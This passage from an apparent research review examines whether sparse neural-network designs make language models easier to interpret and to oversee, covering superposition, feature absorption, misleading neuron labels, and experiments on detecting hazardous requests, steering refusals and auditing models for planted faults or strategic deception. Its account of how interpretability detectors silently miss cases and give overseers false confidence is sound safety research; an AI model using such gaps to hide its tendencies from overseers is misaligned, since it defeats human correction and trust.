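The table lists each method's penalty in capability or computation next to its measured gain in readability. The gains come from different tests on models of different sizes, so the figures cannot be used to rank the methods. No method has both a small penalty and good evidence that typical units are readable in a large language model.

| Method | Cost compared with a dense or ordinary model | Measured gain in readability |
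|---|---|---|
| Conversion to ReLU (Mirzadeh and colleagues) | About 2 points of accuracy; 56 to 67% less computation per token | Not measured |
| ReLU with an L1 penalty (Cetin and colleagues) | At most 0.3 points of accuracy; 17 to 21% faster | Not measured |
| SoLU with LayerNorm (Elhage and colleagues) | Almost none | Interpretable neurons rose from 35 to 60% in models of up to 40 layers, judged on strong activations only |
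| Top-k neurons (Korznikov and colleagues) | 8 times as many neurons for equal loss; 4 to 8 times the MLP computation | Interpretation score rose from 0.605 to 0.866 |
| Codebooks on attention heads (Tamkin and colleagues) | A model of 410 million parameters performed like one of 160 million | Over 30% higher precision than the best neurons, on selected patterns |
| Ordinary MoE (Tian and colleagues for cost) | About a seventh of the computation; about 3 times the memory | Single neurons detect concepts better, but layer outputs are harder to read |
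| MoE-X | Slightly better or worse than an ordinary MoE, depending on size | Board reconstruction in chess rose from 0.734 to 0.840 |
| Mixture of Wide Experts (Mankash and colleagues) | Gives up about 85% of an ordinary MoE's improvement in loss | Readability of outputs rose from 0.375 (dense) to 0.523 |
| Sparse attention (Draye and colleagues) | Loss 0.6 to 1.8% higher | 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads per circuit on most tasks |
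| Parity Transformer (Mack and colleagues) | About 8 to 14 times the training cost | Better than SAEs at detecting concepts and avoiding absorption; worse interpretation scores |
| Sparse weights (Gao and colleagues) | 100 to 1,000 times the computation, in training and use | Circuits about 16 times smaller |

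## Whether the complexity moves to places that are harder to inspect

A sparse model that performs as well as a dense one has to solve the same problem. If its neurons look simpler, the complexity may have moved to another part of the network. This objection applies to most of the gains in readability described so far, because researchers usually measured them only in the part of the network they had made sparse.

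### What the network has to carry

Part of the objection is necessarily true. If a model has to distinguish a thousand equally likely situations to predict the next token, the network must carry about 10 bits of information about the situation at every stage, whether in one neuron or many. The neurons in any one layer can carry less than this, because the residual stream can carry information past a layer unchanged.

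The parameters also need a minimum number of bits. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves this for a network that must be able to compute any ordered list of logical functions, each the AND of two inputs, where only the parameters determine which list it computes. Ten functions have about 3.6 million possible orders, so the parameters need at least 22 bits to specify the order alone. For m functions, the minimum grows in proportion to m·log m. The proof assumes nothing about activation functions or connections, so it applies to both sparse and dense networks.

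A network can be much more complicated than its task requires, so simplifying one part of it need not complicate another. Finding out whether the complexity moves somewhere harder to inspect requires measurements of both the sparse and the dense network.

### Counting the bits

In the main top-k model of Korznikov and colleagues, 8 of 8,192 neurons are active in each layer, and the choice of neurons can convey about 89 bits per token. An MoE layer that selects 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible selections, so its choice can convey about 40 bits per token. Over the 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, that comes to about 1,900 bits per token. These figures are upper limits, and the networks may use much less.

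Sparsity increases the share of a layer's information capacity that comes from which neurons are active. The dense layer with the same loss as the top-k model has 1,024 neurons. At 16 bits per activation, it can carry up to 16,384 bits, of which at most 1,024, or 6 per cent, come from which neurons are active. In the top-k layer, the choice of eight active neurons can carry up to 89 bits and their strengths at most 128, so the choice accounts for 41 per cent of the capacity. Meaning can therefore move from the strengths of activations to the combination of active neurons, even though the layer's total capacity is about 75 times smaller.

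This shift does not necessarily make a network harder to interpret. If each neuron has its own meaning, the eight active neurons can be read as a list of eight statements. If meanings belong to pairs of neurons, as in the pair code, the reader has to learn the meanings of up to 33.5 million pairs. Choosing the eight active neurons takes 89 bits in both cases. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes networks with far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features, so someone who has to interpret patterns has the most items to deal with.

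### Where the complexity could go

The table grades the evidence that sparsity moved complexity to each possible destination.

| Destination | What researchers found | Evidence of displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Small activations | In SoLU models, a LayerNorm can enlarge weak traces of other features | Moderate: the mechanism follows from the formula, but researchers examined only one neuron in detail |
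| Residual stream and shared outputs | A standard MoE's layer outputs were less readable than a dense model's | Moderate: a direct comparison, but of one model of each kind |
| Routing choices | Many experts handle several unrelated topics | Weak: a dense model has no router to compare |
| Attention | Circuits in the top-k model leave out the attention layers | None: the researchers did not compare attention in the sparse and dense models |
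| Combinations across layers | Ordinary models may spread some features over several layers | Weak: no comparison with sparse models |
| Number of units | The top-k layer needed eight times as many neurons as a dense layer with the same loss | Strong |

Some of these places are hard to read even in dense models. The attention layers of a top-k model may be no more complicated than those of a dense one, in which case sparsity has not moved complexity into them.

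The residual stream has room for a lot of hidden structure. In *The Ball and the Box*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) calculate how long a vector must be for a layer of threshold units to read the AND of every pair of features stored in it. With a million features, ten of them active at a time, their formula gives a length of about 1,400 for all 500 billion ANDs to be correct with high probability. The formula is exact only in the limit of large numbers, and each AND still needs its own unit to read it. Even so, a residual stream of ordinary size could make more combinations available to later layers than anyone could list.

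The evidence about combinations across layers comes from dictionaries fitted to ordinary models. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Lindsey and colleagues fitted one dictionary to many layers at once and found entries that contributed substantially to most of them. They considered this consistent with features being in superposition across layers, but not proof of it. In an 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared a transcoder whose features could write to several layers with a set of single-layer transcoders of the same total size. With the cross-layer transcoder, the share of influence from input to output that passed only through described features was 61 per cent rather than 37, and the average path was 2.3 steps rather than 3.7. Describing each layer separately may therefore split one step into several. However, shorter paths also have fewer chances to run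 into something unexplained, which could account for part of the higher share.

The other 39 per cent of the influence passed through error terms, which hold whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce. The dictionary therefore looks simple partly because some of the complexity has moved into these terms. Marks and colleagues found that removing the error terms from the residual stream severely damaged a model's performance. A network with built-in sparsity has no such error term.

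### Entries that are silent when they should be active

The exceptions to a unit's description can also hide complexity. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied this in SAEs by looking for entries that indicate a word's first letter, a convenient test because the right answer is always known.

Feature splitting, in which several narrower entries in a sparse autoencoder replace one general entry, is fairly harmless. In one sparse autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, the letter L had two entries, one for words beginning with a lower-case "l" and one for words beginning with an upper-case "L". Someone who finds both can still detect the letter reliably.

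Features do not always split into meaningful parts. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that Makelov and colleagues found a yes-or-no property in GPT-2 spread over at least ten dictionary entries, each active on a small, mostly separate set of prompts with no evident theme. Using artificial data with only two true features, they also showed that a random dictionary of 1,000 entries could have a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. The number of units can therefore grow even when there is no new structure to describe.

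Feature absorption is more dangerous. Another SAE had an entry that seemed to mean "starts with S" and detected such words with an F1 of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", even though the model could spell the word. Instead, a second entry, which activated on "short" and its variants, supplied the "starts with S" signal. Its direction matched the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as closely as the main entry's did, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount.

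Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by removing entries one at a time. Removing the "short" entry greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, and no other entry had a comparable effect. When they left out the "starts with S" part of the entry's direction and removed only the rest, the preference changed little.

The sparsity penalty causes absorption when one feature always implies another. In a toy experiment, researchers used four features with perpendicular directions. The first was present 25 per cent of the time and the others 5 per cent each. When the features were independent, an SAE recovered all four perfectly. When the second feature could appear only alongside the first, the first feature's entry stopped responding whenever the second was present, and the second feature's entry supplied both directions.

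Training favours this solution because it lowers the total average activation while keeping the reconstruction perfect. If every feature has a strength of 1, separate entries for the first two features have a total average activation of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. With absorption, the first entry is active only 20 per cent of the time, so the total falls to 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. If every dictionary vector must have length 1, the second entry needs an activation of 1.41 to supply both directions, but the total is still only 0.27.

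Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs, with average rates of up to about 35 per cent. They consider their measure an underestimate, because it counts only cases where a single other entry takes over and the main entries are completely inactive. But the measure depends on thresholds they set by hand, and they did not estimate its false-positive rate. All the language-model tests concerned first letters, so the rate for a concept such as deception could be quite different.

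An overseer faces a particular danger from a detector that is nearly always right when it activates but sometimes fails to activate when it should, for no visible reason. Reading the passages that activate it most would only increase the overseer's confidence in it. Barez and colleagues list such false confidence from partial understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety.

A cap on active neurons could create the same incentive inside a language model. If a neuron for dogs also writes whatever a neuron for animals would have written, the animal neuron can stay silent, which frees one of the layer's eight active slots. An automated interpretation test would rarely detect this, because few of the randomly chosen examples on which the animal neuron is silent would mention a dog. But building sparsity into a model does not always cause absorption. The features of the Parity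 Transformer showed almost none, even though only 48 directions are active at a time.

### Descriptions that change with the text

A unit can also look simple because researchers have examined only one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the language model BERT and read the ten that activated each neuron most in each collection. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meanings of songs. Those from a set of Wikipedia passages began with dates, and those from novels described people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each set suggested a clear but unrelated meaning for the neuron. The neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

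Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's representation space, and a simple classifier could tell most of the collections apart. Nearby sentences within a region tend to be similar, so the top ten sentences in almost any direction will have something in common. Annotators are also inclined to see patterns, although they saw far fewer in random sets of sentences.

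The study is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than its wording suggests. Its "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final output vector, and researchers have less reason to expect these to be meaningful than MLP neurons. Also, the activation ranges of the top sentences from different collections overlapped in only 38 per cent of comparisons, so some of the conflicting meanings came from comparing strong activations with weaker ones.

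Still, it shows that a description needs testing on text unlike the text it was based on. Korznikov and colleagues' top-k neurons come from a model trained only on children's stories. A neuron in a broader model might respond to hunger in stories and to something unrelated in legal documents or code.

### Computing with shared neurons

Superposition usually refers to storing features, but networks can also compute new features with shared neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer could compute the AND of every pair of inputs. The obvious method uses one neuron per pair, so a thousand inputs would need 499,500 neurons. Each neuron outputs ReLU(A + B − 1), which is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

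In the shared version, each neuron reads a random set of inputs, adds them up and subtracts 1, so it is active when at least two of them are on. Suppose twenty neurons read both A and B, among other inputs. When only A and B are on, all twenty output 1, so their average is 1. When only A and C are on, a neuron in this group responds only if it also reads C. If one of the twenty does, the average is 0.05, which a later layer can treat as zero. A neuron that reads ten inputs can be activated by any of 45 pairs, so its activity alone is weak evidence of which pair is present, and identifying the pair requires the group's average.

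Hänni and colleagues prove that the number of neurons this method needs grows much more slowly than the number of inputs if few inputs are on at once. The reduction in neurons may be small or absent at realistic sizes, because the formula multiplies by the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs, which is about 25 billion for a million inputs.

They also show that a deep network with layers of width d can imitate sparse logical circuits of width about d^1.5. Adler and Shavit's construction for pairwise ANDs gets closer to d², nearly reaching their upper limit of about d²/log d features. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, ignoring unknown constants, the two formulas give about 33,000 and 105,000 features. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) links the higher figure to Adler and Shavit's rounding of results to 0 or 1 after each stage. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns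 against comparing the figures directly, because the two constructions solve different tasks. The upper limit applies to networks that must be able to compute any function in a large family, so it does not determine how many features a particular trained network computes.

Small networks can learn to share neurons in this way, depending on the loss they are trained to minimise. In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. When training minimised the squared error, the network handled half of the inputs well and ignored the rest. When it minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, the network handled all 100 about equally well. Each input then used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs.

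If dense layers in language models compute near the theoretical limit, eight times as many neurons would not be enough to give each feature its own neuron. Training might then push the excess into attention or combinations across layers. *Compressed Computation* (2025) argues that models face strong pressure to pack computation into as few neurons as possible, because a layer can store exponentially more features than it can compute. A strict cap on active neurons does, however, make the packing method of Hänni and colleagues harder to use, because that method needs many neurons to be active together so that their errors average out, and eight are too few for much averaging.

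### Longer descriptions that are easier to check

Even if the complexity moves into a larger number of units, the result may still be an improvement, because the layer with more units can have a shorter description. When Korznikov and colleagues compressed a sparse layer into 1,024 dense neurons, each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. Listing everything the dense neurons respond to would therefore take about 150,000 entries, while the sparse layer would need only 8,192 if each of its neurons has one meaning.

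Separate parts are also easier to check. Several people can divide up 8,192 descriptions and test each one separately, and a mistake in one does not invalidate the others. At two minutes per neuron, checking all 40,960 neurons in the five-layer model would take about 1,400 hours, which is tedious but possible. In the dense layer, an engineer who changes one neuron has to consider the effect on about 150 meanings.

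This advantage depends on the parts being separate. With absorption, a correct description of the "starts with S" entry has to list every word for which another entry activates instead, so nobody can check the description without reading those other entries. In a top-k layer, only the k most active neurons stay on, so each neuron's activity also depends on the others. Even if the parts were separate, people would have to delegate the reading of a frontier model to other AI systems.

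### A test for displacement

Researchers would have to measure the whole network to tell whether sparsity simplifies it or only moves the complexity elsewhere. They could train a sparse and a dense model to the same loss on the same data, then describe every part of both, including attention, within a fixed number of words. They would then replace each part's activity with what its description predicts and measure how much of its performance each model keeps. If sparsity simplifies the network, the sparse model should keep more than the dense one. If the complexity has only moved, the descriptions should work better for the sparse model's neurons but worse for its other parts, and the two models should keep about the same amount overall.

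A second measurement would show whether meaning has moved into combinations of neurons. Suppose removing one neuron raises the loss by 0.02 and removing another raises it by 0.03. If removing both raises it by 0.05, their effects are separate. If removing both raises it by 0.20, the network was using them together or as substitutes for each other, and describing each neuron separately would leave that out. Researchers could compare how often such interactions occur in sparse and dense models of equal ability.

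Reading combinations from a layer with a probe would not show that the network uses them. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of inputs readable, even though the network has not been trained to use it. Small circuits are also inconclusive evidence, because the search for them can find circuits that the full model does not use. Researchers would also need to test the descriptions on several kinds of text and on every passage where a concept occurs, including passages where its unit is inactive.

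None of the studies described here has compared whole networks in this way. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim came closest by studying individual weights. They found a sixfold advantage for the sparse story model, which is evidence that its MLP layers really are simpler, but they did not examine the attention weights, where some of the complexity could have moved.

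## Whether readable units help an overseer find and fix problems

Simpler units help an overseer only if they make some useful task easier than it is with an ordinary model. Four tasks matter most. Detection means noticing a hazardous request, or a tendency that ordinary testing misses. Prediction means working out how the model will behave on untried inputs. Tracing means finding the mechanism behind a known fault, and correction means changing that mechanism without damaging the rest of the model.

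Researchers already attempt all four on ordinary models, using probes, SAEs, transcoders or the models' own neurons. A sparse model therefore has to do better than the best of these methods, and very few experiments have compared them.

### Detecting hazardous requests

Mankash and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison. In their Mixture of Wide Experts (MoWE), each expert writes to its own output coordinate. They used these coordinates to detect requests for help making explosives, then ran the same test on their dense model.

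The requests came in matched pairs, such as a question about how to build a bomb and the same question about a wooden birdhouse. The researchers recorded each coordinate's largest relative value in the request, which gave 14,592 numbers per request across 19 layers. They fitted detectors on 160 requests, chose the cut-offs on 40 more, and tested the detectors on 100 hazardous and 100 benign requests that used new sentence templates.

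| Detector | MoWE: hazards caught | MoWE: false alarms | Dense: hazards caught | Dense: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven coordinates chosen from one example | 41 | 11 | 3 | 11 |
| Seven coordinates chosen from the 160 requests | 84 | 24 | 85 | 48 |
| Linear classifier (15 coordinates in MoWE, 28 in dense) | 99 | 8 | 86 | 1 |

With the linear classifier, MoWE made 9 errors in 200 and the dense model made 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The dense detector might even be more useful in practice, because real hazardous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 were hazardous, these rates would give about 81 false alarms for each hazard caught with MoWE and about 12 with the dense model. (Both figures are rough, since they come from only 100 benign requests.)

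MoWE had a much clearer advantage when the researchers chose coordinates from a single example. This matters because an overseer looking for a hidden tendency may have few or no examples of it, and so can't train a good classifier. But a detector that misses 59 hazards in 100 is still poor. The test was also easy in one respect, because the paired requests differed only in the object they named and a detector that recognised words for explosives would have done well.

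### Turning detection into refusal

In the second half of the experiment, Mankash and colleagues tried to make the model refuse. They took one example in which the model was partway through an apology and recorded the seven largest coordinate values. Whenever the linear classifier flagged a request, they added these values to the same coordinates. Every request ended with the opening words of a reply, "I am", and they counted a refusal if the most likely next word was "unable", "sorry", "not" or "afraid".

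MoWE refused 99 of the 100 hazardous requests and 9 of the 100 benign ones. The dense model refused 2 of the hazardous requests and none of the benign ones. Across both kinds of request, MoWE was right 95 per cent of the time and the dense model 51 per cent.

The seven values probably encode grammar more than refusal. Six of the seven have labels for auxiliary verbs, contractions, negation and similar function words, and every successful change made the next word "not". The change also worked on all eight benign requests that the classifier had wrongly flagged. The classifier therefore decided which requests to refuse, and the seven values only turned "I am" into "I am not". The researchers did not examine the rest of the reply, which could still have complied with the request, as in "I am not an expert, but here is how".

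The comparison also did not give the dense model its best method. Mankash and colleagues changed seven values in each model, which suits a model that concentrates its information in a few coordinates. On the last token, only 722 of MoWE's 14,592 coordinates are active, so seven are about 1 per cent of the active ones, compared with about 0.05 per cent in the dense model, where nearly all coordinates are active. Researchers who steer dense models usually add a steering vector, the average difference between the model's activations on two kinds of text, such as refusals and helpful answers. This changes every coordinate at once and does not require any of them to be readable.

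An even simpler system would skip steering and return a standard refusal whenever the classifier flagged a request. With the dense model's classifier, this system would refuse at least 86 hazardous requests and one benign one, and would be correct about 92.5 per cent of the time. Most of the apparent gap between the two models therefore comes from the method of refusal.

Another of their tests shows how imprecise such changes can be. They copied seven coordinate values from the prompt "A right angle is 90" to the prompt "A rectangle has four". The most likely next word changed from "sides" to "degrees", which none of 500 random sets of coordinates achieved. But the probability of "sides" fell from 23 per cent to under 1 per cent, while "degrees" reached only 10 per cent, so the change disrupted the original prediction more than it redirected it to "degrees".

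### Predicting a failure

The best evidence that readable circuits help predict a model's errors comes from a list-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a weight-sparse model. The circuit averages its signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so they could predict that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The model made these errors as the activation carrying the average shrank, which supports their explanation.

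The circuit also implies that the opposite error can occur. Unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list should raise the average and make the model close the list with two brackets instead of one. Gao and colleagues produced this error in the sparse model too.

Dense models of similar ability shared the failure on long lists, so an overseer could study a small sparse model to find test cases for a dense one. The shared failure is weaker evidence that the two models work the same way, since a dense model could lose track of a long list for some other reason. It is also unclear how much the circuit was needed to find the failure, because someone who tested only outputs might well have tried long lists, and the experiment did not include such a tester for comparison. The misleading comment is less obvious to try, so it is probably a better example of what the circuit contributed.

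### Tracing and correcting faults in ordinary models

Researchers can do much of this work without engineered sparsity. On subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of an ordinary model's neurons were as small as equally faithful circuits made of SAE entries. Using neurons also avoids the errors an SAE introduces.

The researchers then traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An automatic search found 257 important neurons. From these, the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. Changing five of the groups altered the model's top prediction in the way their labels implied. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. In a set of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state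 in most cases.

This is a good demonstration of tracing, but it leaves more than 90 per cent of the circuit's neurons unexplained. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Engineered sparsity could help if it made circuits much smaller, as Gao and colleagues report for weight sparsity.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced and changed an unwanted behaviour in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, and reported the work in *Circuits Updates*. The model correctly answered all 129 questions in a two-choice test, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when the user first stated a harmful purpose. They found that features for harm and refusal together reduced the model's attention to the correct answer. Suppressing one refusal feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

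The result shows that an SAE-like dictionary can support tracing and control in a model not designed to be readable. The change may not count as a correction, because it made the model more helpful to people who said they intended harm. The accuracy figure also does not measure the change's other effects. The researchers describe the work as preliminary.

An overseer may need only a simple probe to detect a problem. According to Arora and colleagues, supervised methods, which learn from labelled examples, often outperform sparse dictionaries in applications. A probe can combine any number of neurons to detect the property it was trained on, so the individual neurons don't each need a single meaning. Readable units should help more when nobody has labelled examples, or when the overseer doesn't yet know what to look for.

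### Whether readable features give better control

A unit's label does not establish what the unit does. A post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes two dictionary features in nearby layers that both responded to the word "green" and promoted green-related words. When a model answered "Green", suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The labels and top examples did not show which feature affected the answer.

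In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how the interpretability of SAEs relates to how well they can be used to control a model. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, and measured interpretability with an automated interpretation score. To measure control, they amplified individual features while the model followed instructions. A language model then rated the text for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that gets zero on any of them scores zero overall.

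Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.298 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.159 to 0.419). This is the share of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. The more interpretable of two SAEs therefore also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent if the two scores were unrelated.

Part of this modest relationship may come from sparsity affecting both scores. When Wang and colleagues compared SAEs with similar numbers of active entries, the average τ was only 0.165, and its confidence interval included zero. τ was highest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54 with about 50 active entries. It was slightly but not significantly negative with 520 or more.

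They also looked for the features that steer best. They measured how much amplifying each feature changed the probabilities of the most likely next words, then kept the features with the largest effects. This improved steering scores by about 53 per cent over the best earlier selection method. Among the selected features, interpretability no longer correlated with steering scores.

The study compares averages for whole SAEs, so it does not show whether the readable features within one SAE steer better than the unreadable ones. It also concerns SAEs fitted after the model was trained, and a model's own neurons might behave differently. Still, it is a good reason to measure a unit's effect directly before choosing to change it, rather than assume that a higher interpretation score means better control.

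### Readable neurons without engineered sparsity

Two recent pieces of work from Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, challenge the need for special designs. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary MoE model. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of its expert neurons' activations to zero on each run, the loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They conclude that most neurons have one role that matters far more than any others.

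AI agents then wrote descriptions of individual neurons. Using these descriptions, a language model could distinguish text that activates a neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. New text written from the descriptions could also activate neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a demanding test, because a description has to work on inputs outside the examples it came from.

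The weak activations may matter more than the researchers suggest. If β is 0.05, as in the earlier calculations, a 2.9 per cent rise in loss is equivalent to training with about 43 per cent less computation. Text that activates a neuron is also easier to distinguish from random text than from similar text that should not activate it. The descriptions are therefore most reliable for strong activations, as with SoLU.

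An MoE model already has some built-in sparsity, but dense models seemed roughly similar to MoE models in Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The paper estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a dense model, about 90 per cent of neurons have one main role when their positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7 per cent have two related roles, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained.

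The essay is informal, and Cammarata says that the percentages depend on where one sets the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one role. An audit that left 3 per cent of the positive and negative sides unexplained would also miss 60,000 cases in a model with a million neurons. Even so, if the estimate is roughly right, engineered sparsity can improve on ordinary neurons much less than most of its supporters assumed. The forum author testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, finds the work convincing but points out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to those laboratories' unpublished designs.

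### Using a sparse model to explain a dense one

Gao and colleagues trained bridges between a sparse model and a dense one, which offer a way to use sparsity without deploying a sparse model. Before each attention and MLP layer, a bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that converts them back. Training includes hybrid runs that switch from one model to the other partway through, and the hybrid's predictions are trained to match the dense model's.

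To test a bridge, the researchers changed one node of a circuit in the sparse model and used the decoder to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In their second test, which showed a weaker effect, the node distinguished Python lines that should end in a colon, such as "while True", from lines that should not, such as "return True". The corresponding change made the dense model more likely to put a colon after "return True".

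These results come from two tasks and four-layer models. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge is in effect an SAE whose entries are the sparse model's activations, so it may leave out something that matters, which is the central weakness of SAEs. A hybrid can also match the dense model's predictions on ordinary text without reproducing behaviour that ordinary text rarely triggers. A hidden tendency that appeared once in a million tokens would have almost no effect on the training loss.

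Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of behaviour, such as deception, refusal or the pursuit of goals. This would need far less computation than explaining a whole frontier model. It would also require text in which the behaviour occurs, which an overseer may not have.

### From labelled units to a judgement about a model

An overseer usually wants to know something about the whole model, such as whether it would deceive its users if it could do so unnoticed. The overseer could not answer this from a list of a million correct labels. A neuron labelled "deception" could help the model follow a crime novel, warn someone about fraud or mislead a user. The label fits all three, so the overseer would still have to find out how that neuron combines with others in each situation.

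The circuits that researchers understand best perform very simple tasks. Gao and colleagues chose three to work through by hand because they looked simple. Even at their rate of about a day each, one person would need about 400 working years to explain 100,000 behaviours. General tendencies would probably take longer to explain than single tasks, because they can appear in many settings. A tendency to flatter users, for instance, might affect medical advice, code reviews and small talk through largely different neurons.

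Gao and colleagues expect circuits for complex behaviour in capable models to be extremely large, and they think some of this behaviour may have no simple description. They hope that AI systems will do most of the interpreting and that sparse circuits will give those systems simpler parts to work with. The agents that Tigges and colleagues used can already describe single neurons, but readable units do not solve the separate problem of combining many such descriptions into a reliable judgement about a model.

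### What laboratories are doing

The leading laboratories have moved towards methods for their existing models. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress empirically.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. According to Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, the team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially detecting misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey's reasons include that newer models can solve more problems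 without writing out their reasoning, and that recent incidents, such as cyberattacks on real systems, need to be investigated.

The team's newer tools can work on models not built to be readable. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe one that applies a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts the model represents there. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did.

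Gao and colleagues at OpenAI would like to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, in case the same kinds of circuit appear in larger dense models. They do not propose sparse weights for frontier models. OpenAI has also shown interest in reading ordinary neurons. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

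### The missing comparison

No study described here has tested whether auditors find more faults in a sparse model than in an equally capable dense one. To test this, researchers would plant the same fault in both models and give each model to a separate group of auditors, without telling them whether there was a fault or what it was. The auditors of the dense model would need the best available tools, including probes, SAEs and neuron descriptions. A third group, with access only to the model's outputs, would show whether looking inside helped. The researchers would also have to check that each repair left the model's other abilities intact.

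If 50 per cent of auditors given the dense model found the fault, and 70 per cent of those given the sparse one did, the study would need about 93 auditors per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. AI agents could serve as auditors at low cost, though the result might not apply to human auditors. A larger obstacle is that the sparse models with the clearest circuits are too small to have the faults that worry overseers most, such as strategic deception.
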